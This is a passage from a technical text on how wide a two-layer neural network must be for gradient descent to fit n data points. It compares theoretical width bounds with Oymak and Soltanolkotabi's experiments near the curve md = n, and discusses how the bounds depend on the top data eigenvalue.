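For inputs in the plane, this lower bound is of the right order. The circle example has a margin γ of order 1/n, so the general bound of log(n)/γ² for the logistic loss would give a width of order n² log n. Munteanu and colleagues prove that order log(n)/γ units are enough in two dimensions, which is order n log n here. In higher dimensions, they conjecture that some data sets require order 1/γ² units, up to logarithmic factors. Their candidate has 1/γ² random points with random labels, in a space whose dimension is of order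 log(1/γ). If its margin is of order γ, a much smaller network would not have enough weights to store the labels.

For the squared loss, we can estimate how much a typical unit changes. If the hidden weights travel a total distance of order √(n/λ0), the squared changes of all mn products w_r·x_i add up to at most order Λn/λ0. Their average is therefore at most of order

Λ/(mλ0).

Once m is large compared with Λ/λ0, which is about 80 in the example, most units keep the same state, active or inactive, on most inputs. The ReLU bound nΛ³/λ0⁴ is larger than Λ/λ0 by a factor of nΛ²/λ0³ to allow for changes concentrated on a few inputs, which the average does not rule out.

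This gap applies to ordinary output weights of ±1/√m. With cancelling pairs and large enough output weights, a width of order (Λ/λ0) log n is enough for the kernel regime, as found earlier.

### The boundary near md = n

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested how wide a network must be for training to succeed on random data. They drew n = 100 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere and gave them independent standard normal labels. They varied the width m and the dimension d up to 25, with ten runs for each combination. A run succeeded if the length of the error vector fell below 0.0025 times the length of the label vector within 15,000 steps. They used softplus and ReLU activations, with step sizes of 0.15 and 0.1.

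A visible boundary close to the curve md = n separated successful combinations from unsuccessful ones. With n = 200 inputs, the boundary was sharper and even closer to the curve. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi conclude that a parameter count only slightly above n may be enough for random data.

The counting argument explains the failures below the curve, because an exact fit is impossible there for almost all labels. In the experiment, gradient descent needed few parameters beyond this minimum. Some runs just above the curve may have failed only because they ran out of time, since the initial kernel is nearly singular when md is close to n and training is therefore slow.

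At n = 100 and d = 25, the curve corresponds to four hidden units. For softplus, Λ is about 9 and λ0 is roughly 0.04, so nΛ/λ0² is about half a million. With the proof's constant of 9,200, the theorem requires more than 4 billion units.

The boundary may differ for other data. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that worst-case inputs may need many more parameters, and mention two identical inputs with different labels, which no network can fit. The points on a line are a more useful example because a network can fit them. A network with biases needs 98 units instead of four to fit 100 such points in 25 dimensions.

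### The dependence on the top data eigenvalue

The experiment used random inputs on the sphere, for which n and d determine Λ almost completely. Razborov also used random or perpendicular inputs, as did Dana and colleagues. None of these experiments varied the spectrum while holding n and d fixed, so they do not test the powers of Λ in the theorems' width requirements.

Some dependence on the spectrum is unavoidable. If the inputs spread evenly over only k of the d dimensions, with n ≥ k, then Λ = n/k. By the counting argument, m must be at least n/k, so the necessary width grows at least in proportion to Λ, while the ReLU bound grows as Λ³.

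In other cases, a large Λ hardly matters. For example, the thousand inputs with 60° between every pair have a Λ of about 500, but they are linearly independent, so a width of order n/σ_min²(X) is enough, and this width does not depend on Λ.

A simple test would be to append a constant coordinate to random inputs. In the earlier example of a bias, this raised Λ about 300-fold but only halved λ0. The bound nΛ³/λ0⁴ then grows by a factor of about 400 million, while the minimum from counting parameters hardly changes. The largest stable step size would fall by about the same factor as Λ rises, so the experiment would need correspondingly more steps. Otherwise, slow training could be mistaken for insufficient width.
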